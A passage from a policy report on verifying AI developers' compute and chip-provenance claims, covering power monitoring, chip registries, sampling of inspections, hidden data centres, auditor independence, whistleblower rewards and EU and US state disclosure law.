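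3. Match the pattern. The auditor compares the rise and fall of power use or network traffic with what the declared work should produce.

The first method can make an honest but inefficient developer look guilty. In the example, the chips were on for 7.2 million chip-hours. At the assumed efficiency of 45%, the declared work needs only 5.6 million, so the other 1.6 million look suspicious even if the developer really ran at 35%. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor could help the developer reach 45%, but a rival state may not want to teach that skill.

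Electricity use alone is a poor measure of computation, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on its voltage, the length of the numbers and even their values, and the operator controls all of these. An operator can therefore run the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. From tests on Nvidia's A100, the researchers calculated that power readings might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. This ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work can use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit, but the researchers also found a schedule that would hide work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity.

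Under the tightest restrictions considered, which include letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059. For the 10,000 chips above, that still allows about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly half the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

Pattern matching has given better results so far. Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to measure the current flowing into an AI chip. The operator declared that the chip was answering queries but switched it to training for short periods. The monitor detected all 188 switches, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

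If 10,000 chips each had a monitor with that false-alarm rate, the auditor would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour and would have to look for groups of alarms instead of investigating each one. The monitor also depends on an earlier recording of the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and raise no alarm later. A developer with smuggled data or an unreported model might also hide one training run inside another, and the patterns of the two runs would be much more alike than those of training and answering queries.

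### Counting chips from the factory

None of this helps with chips in a building the auditor has never heard of. To find out whether such chips exist, the auditor needs to know how many were made and where they all went. The chip registry that IAPS recommended for location checks could supply this information if it recorded every chip from the factory onwards. The mass balance is then

missing = made − installed − stored or in transit − destroyed

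If factories made a million chips of one type, and the registry lists 930,000 in data centres, 50,000 in warehouses or in transit to buyers, and 15,000 destroyed, then 5,000 are missing. That is more chips than Unemployment Labs thinks were used to train Kimi K3.

This method suits chips much better than ore. Nobody knows exactly how much coltan a hillside can produce, and one sack can be divided or mixed with another. Chips are separate, numbered objects, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips need, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

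An auditor could also check the number of chips that packaging plants report against memory makers' deliveries, because each type of AI chip needs a fixed number of memory stacks. To hide a batch, a plant would then need a memory maker to falsify its figures too. A count of chips could in principle be exact, whereas diamond trade statistics can expose only large discrepancies.

Baker and colleagues would check the registry by following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections and possibly cameras. They suggest exempting owners of only a few chips, which would spare universities and small companies a lot of paperwork. But a smuggler could assemble a large cluster through many small buyers, so the registry would still have to record how many exempt chips there are.

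### What the registry would miss

The largest gap is the AI chips that companies have already bought. Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of these millions of chips, though researchers have reconstructed part of one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

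Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show where they are, and Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. The share is low partly because Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, and a government with legal powers could do better. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to find. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had reached China by the end of 2025.

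Resale creates more gaps over time. The seller has to report the new owner, but a bankrupt cloud company or a dealer in used servers may fail to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests adding tracking to old chips through software updates, but acknowledges that owners could decline to install them.

Failed chips also make the balance easier to falsify. In a large cluster some chips break every month, and an owner can report a working chip as scrap and sell it. If owners of a million chips wrote off 3% a year and one in ten of those write-offs was false, 3,000 working chips would leave the registry each year. The registry could prevent this by removing a chip only after an inspector has received it or watched someone destroy it.

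A registry would miss chips made outside the system, so an American one built on Nvidia's sales couldn't test Meituan's claim about LongCat-2.0. A registry for an international agreement would need China's factories to take part. The countries would also have to agree on what counts as an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that if developers learn to pool gaming chips for large training runs, monitoring those chips would intrude on ordinary people's privacy.

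### How many chips does an inspector need to check?

Inspectors can't examine millions of chips, but they don't need to. They can rely on random samples, as a verifier does when replaying parts of a training run. Suppose a share *f* of the chips in a registry are missing, or someone has swapped them for dummies, and an inspector picks entries at random and asks to see each chip. Rearranging the formula for replays gives the number of checks *n* needed for a chance *P* of finding at least one problem:

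*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*)

If 2% of the chips are missing, an inspector needs 149 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) is 148.3. This number is practically the same for a stock of 100,000 chips as for 10 million.

| Share missing or swapped | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
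| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | about 15,000 |

The percentages can be misleading, though, because a training run needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share of the world's stock. In a registry of 100,000 chips, 2% is 2,000, about enough to train Kimi K3. In a registry of 10 million, the same 2,000 chips are 0.02%, and the inspector would need about 15,000 checks to have a good chance of finding even one of them missing.

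The formula also assumes that the owner can't influence the result. Suppose the inspector sends the owner the 149 serial numbers a week ahead, and the owner brings back or replaces nine out of ten of the missing chips on the list. The effective share of missing chips falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of finding one drops from 95% to 26%, or to zero if the owner can replace them all.

A biased list is just as damaging, because an inspector can check every entry in the registry without finding a problem if the missing chips were never in it. Sampling buildings instead of chips can also make the sample unreliable. Suppose one of 50 equally sized data centres has sold all its chips. Again 2% are missing, but an inspector who visits five of the buildings has only a 10% chance of choosing the empty one, even if they count every chip in all five. The inspector should draw serial numbers from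 the whole registry and reveal each one on arrival, or have the chips sign a random number remotely, as in a location check.

As with pings, some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. If 1% are, 149 checks will find about 1.5 missing chips on average. The auditor therefore needs to set a deadline for the owner to produce them, and to check a larger second sample if the owner can't.

### Looking for hidden data centres

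An auditor could instead search for the buildings that house the chips. Large data centres are conspicuous, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

Many important training runs would fit in a smaller building. At about 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling, the 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells that probably trained K3 would need only 4 to 6 megawatts. A developer could also split a larger run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips drawing about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. They think a state could hide each site and would accept a training run that cost 30% more as a result. Roughly 500 data centres already have more than 10 megawatts of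 capacity, and most of the industry's power goes to work other than AI, so even a site that inspectors can see may not attract attention.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips first and searching for data centre buildings as a supplement. Baker and colleagues also consider satellite images too easy to evade to be relied on alone. They put more weight on what people could reveal, because a secret data centre needs builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers as well as AI researchers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models.

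Baker and colleagues designed their whistleblower scheme for a government that watches its employees closely. The company would regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control, and every visit would last equally long, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. Staff could also read the declarations about their own work there and say whether they were true. The scheme might still fail if a government used a small, loyal team and told everyone else very little. Baker and colleagues also expect such teams to shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering, and AI has taken over much more of it since they wrote in 2025.

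Hiding a project from one detection method can make it easier to find by another. A data centre on the seabed would be hard to see from space, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees might talk. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously studied whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal such a site.

Searches will probably become harder as training becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year, so a run that took 10,000 chips in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites would be the first part of an agreement to fail as the number of chips needed falls. Tracking new chips would be less affected, and if it succeeds, inspectors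 have to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

### Does everything depend on tracking chips first?

Research on monitoring data centres often sets aside the problem of undeclared chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording all the traffic in and out of a cluster, and describes preventing undeclared computing resources as "fully outside of the scope", which is reasonable for a paper about one device. But if a government helps its companies build a secret data centre, those companies can pass every test at the sites inspectors know about. Two states that distrust each other would therefore need reliable chip tracking, which does not exist, before signed records, replays or power meters could show that a declaration was complete.

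Koopmanschap and Barten believe it is technically possible, because only a few factories would have to cooperate and governments could stop production as a last resort. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are likely to be the main ones. China would have to let foreigners count the output of its chip factories, and American companies would have to disclose where they keep their most valuable equipment. Scher and Thiergart think a registry could be ready within a year if governments wanted one, but they assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

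The registry would also have to be extremely accurate. K3's run probably used between one in 7,000 and one in 10,000 of the world's AI chips. If the registry lost track of 0.1% of the world's chips, about 20,000 would be missing, and an auditor couldn't rule out a hidden run several times the size of K3's. The auditor could still rule out a run on 100,000 undeclared chips, which would be enough for an agreement that restricts only the largest runs.

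## Who should check the claims, and what keeps the checkers honest?

A registry of chips needs someone to run it and someone else to compare it with developers' claims. The law provides for very little of this. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must record which types of chip trained a model, but only EU officials can ask to see that record. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most advanced models, but they don't require developers to name their chips. Neither the EU code nor the state laws require an outsider to check the hardware.

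### What developers have to disclose

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document the computing resources used in training (such as the number of operations), the training time and the energy use. It doesn't mention types of chip. Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply. Its form includes the "hardware days" spent on each type of chip, with the example of 400,000 Nvidia A100 days and 200,000 H100 days. The form doesn't cover where the chips were or who owned them.

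The EU's AI Office can see the hardware days only on request, and must state its legal basis and purpose when it asks. It could then check whether the developer's figures are consistent. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 H100 days. At 35% of peak speed, the chips would have done about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the training should have used around 2,400 megawatt-hours, and an official would notice if the declared energy use was twice that. But the developer supplies the figures for hardware days, operations and energy, and could easily calculate a matching set for chips it never used.

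The documentation duties don't apply to models with a qualifying open-source licence unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of that, so an openly licensed model of its size would normally be exempt. If Unemployment Labs is right about Kimi K3's cluster, 2,000 Blackwells running for three months at 35% of their 16-bit speed would have done about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, but this estimate is too rough to show whether K3 exceeded the threshold.

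Developers calculate their own totals of training operations. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) let them use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. They can work from the number of chips, or from only the size of the model and the amount of training data, which requires no information about chips. For a model near the threshold, 30% is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as DeepSeek-V3's entire training run.

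The guidelines do help define what a complete claim should cover. A developer assessing systemic risk has to count the computing that generated private training data, including answers it threw away. It can leave out exploratory research, failed experiments and the training of another model whose outputs it copied. If Moonshot distilled Anthropic's model, as Michael Kratsios alleged, it could apparently leave out the computing used to train that model but would have to count the computing used to produce the answers. It could only guess at the second amount, because the answers were produced on someone else's chips. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

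California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about eight times the estimate for K3. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers must publish a model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar details, and large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law bans false statements about those risks and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework, so the ban would usually not cover a false statement about chips.

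New York requires a similar report. Its original law also required a yearly independent audit, but the legislature dropped that requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois then became the first state to require such an audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Rule | Does the developer have to name its chips? | Does an outsider audit the answer? |
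|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, by type, to the AI Office on request | No |
| California | No | No |
| New York | No | No |
| Illinois | No | An audit from 2028 covers compliance with the law, which doesn't ask about chips |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable case for self-declaration. If developers had to say publicly which chips they used, people like Will DePue could at least test that statement against a model's weights. But most declarations can't be tested that way, so the next question is who else could check them.

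### When the audited company pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. These conditions rule out the most obvious forms of corruption. But a developer that dislikes an audit can still look for a more lenient auditor the next year.

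An experiment with factories in India shows how much this can matter. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. The state pollution board recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

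In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the pollution board's help. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules for two years.

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
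3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles were just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

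| Readings just below the limit | Plant chose the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors chosen by the plants reported that only 7% of readings were above the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely passed 29% of readings. The new rules reduced false passes by about 80%. Once the audits became more accurate, the plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

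Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each supports the others. Without random assignment, for example, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. Auditors still filed some false reports under the new rules. The pollution board was willing to act on bad results, and had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Accurate audits would probably have changed the plants' behaviour less if nobody had acted on them.

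The Illinois audit has safeguards similar to those in Gujarat's original system, but the developer still chooses the auditor. New York charges large developers a fee to fund its oversight office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A state could use a similar fee to pay auditors it chose itself. A second team could repeat a sample of their checks, by having chips sign random numbers or by replaying parts of a training run. Repeating a check should work even better for training records than for pollution, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while replaying a stored record should give the same result every time, apart from rounding.

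Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and few organisations know enough to audit them. The same auditors and developers would meet repeatedly, and a regulator might hesitate to ban a bad auditor it couldn't replace.

### When the industry runs the scheme

There seems to be no comparable experiment on smelter audits. The most worrying evidence is that all eight smelters linked to Rubaya's coltan had recently passed their audits. Global Witness was looking for smelters with links to the mines, so this doesn't give a failure rate for the whole scheme.

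Even a careful auditor of one smelter usually can't see what other smelters bought from the same mine, which may be a bigger problem than dishonest auditors. Paying auditors from a central fund wouldn't solve this, because they would still need the totals for each mine, which ITSCI keeps confidential. An honest auditor at one data centre would have the same problem if they couldn't see the developer's other sites.

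Nvidia has a more familiar conflict of interest when it tracks its own customers, so CSET wants a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to run the location checks. Certification alone may not make that operator independent, since Gujarat's auditors were certified too. If Nvidia chose the operator and could decline to renew its contract, the operator would have a reason not to find too many missing chips. BIS could avoid this by choosing the operator and paying it a flat fee. CSET also wants one body to be responsible for each chip through every resale, because otherwise each reseller could assume that the next one was keeping track. The chip designers already have the sales records, but if they took on that job, BIS would need to check a sample itself.

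### Public and treaty inspectors

Public inspectors don't depend on the companies they inspect for income, and they can have legal powers that private auditors lack. But they aren't always reliable, so a public inspectorate would need back-checks too. A court in Gujarat introduced private audits because government inspections were failing to control pollution, and in Rwanda, smugglers say that state officials supply tags for Congolese ore.

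A national inspectorate also couldn't settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing, since neither would trust the other's inspectors. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) discusses an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would track chips around the world and check whether developers were using them as they said. Rival states could each send inspectors and examine the evidence together. The body's decision rules would matter as much as its technical skill, because a consensus rule like the Kimberley Process's would let an accused state block a finding against it.

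An international agency could also take too long to set up. Bernabei and colleagues note that seven years passed between the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and the speech that started serious talks on the IAEA. Countries took another four years to negotiate the agency's statute and bring it into force. By comparison, Moonshot released K2 and K3 only a year apart.

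### Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees may know about a false claim long before an inspector arrives. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed without objection on 20 May 2026, would pay them to report export violations. According to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026), BIS would set up a secure website for reports, and credible ones would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days. People whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Employers couldn't punish employees for reporting. A House committee had approved a companion bill in April.

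A $100 million fine would therefore earn a whistleblower $10 million to $30 million, which might persuade someone to risk their career. Large smuggling schemes also involve many people who might notice something. In a case prosecutors brought in Georgia in March, a buyer allegedly acting for a firm in Thailand ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million from a Californian supplier. Salespeople, accountants and shipping agents would all normally handle an order that size.

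But the reward comes out of fines the government collects. A shell company in Southeast Asia may have no money left by the time investigators find it, and then its former employees would get nothing. And the bill rewards information about export violations, not false provenance claims. Before November 2026, a Chinese developer could often lawfully rent Blackwells abroad. An engineer who knew it had done so while claiming to use Hoppers would have had no export violation to report.

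### Trade secrets

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything an auditor needs. Detailed logs could show competitors how a company splits a model across its chips and how efficiently it trains. A cloud provider's records might reveal its other customers' work. The type of chip is much less sensitive, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have shown by publishing it.

Bernabei and colleagues want monitoring software on chips to collect only limited information, such as snapshots of the weights or whether a training run has passed a legal threshold, and not the training data. Weight snapshots are a strange example of limited information, because the weights may be the company's most valuable secret. A hash of the snapshot would be enough until an inspector had a reason to see more.

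They also warn that companies may resist even if the information is harmless. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help unlock an iPhone after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, and Apple fought the demand in court. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so the court never decided whether the government could force Apple to cooperate. A law requiring monitoring software on chips could revive that dispute.

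California's law lets a developer redact trade secrets from published documents, but the developer must describe, as far as possible, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. The EU code requires developers to keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after a model's release. Similar rules for training records would let an investigator return to a claim years later if new evidence emerged. They would work better if the developer also had to give an auditor a hash of the original on the day of publication, so that the developer couldn't later change it undetected.

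### Who pays for a false claim?

Developers currently risk little by making false public statements about their chips. The clearest penalty is for giving the same false information to the EU. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying misleading information, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, into line with the EU's AI Act. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation of its AI law and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but the law doesn't require companies to provide information about their chips.

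These fines are small compared with what a developer might gain. To deter a company that cares only about money, a fine has to be larger than

gain from the false claim / chance of being caught

If a developer gains €50 million by hiding its chips and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed €500 million to deter it. If better checks raise that chance to 50%, a fine of just over €100 million is enough. The EU can't fine a company with a turnover below €500 million more than €15 million, so deterring smaller developers would depend mostly on better checks.

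It is less clear who should pay when the developer didn't know that its claim was false. A developer that rents chips may only be repeating what its cloud provider said. California's ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, though it doesn't cover claims about chips. A similar exemption for provenance claims would protect honest companies, but it would also give developers a reason not to question their suppliers closely. The conflict-minerals rule gave companies the same incentive by accepting "unknown" without a penalty.

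The alternative is to hold the developer responsible for false claims whether or not it knew they were false. The developer would then probably demand serial numbers and signed records from its cloud provider, and a contract making the provider pay if they were false. That puts the cost on the provider, which is best able to check the chips. However, small developers might struggle to get such terms from a large provider, and if naming the chips remained voluntary, many would probably not name them. Strict liability therefore makes sense only if disclosure is mandatory.

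US officials can currently accuse a developer of using smuggled chips without publishing any evidence, and a developer they wrongly accuse could lose customers and investors. Records that an independent auditor had already checked would help the developer defend itself, so honest developers have a reason to accept audits before any law requires them.
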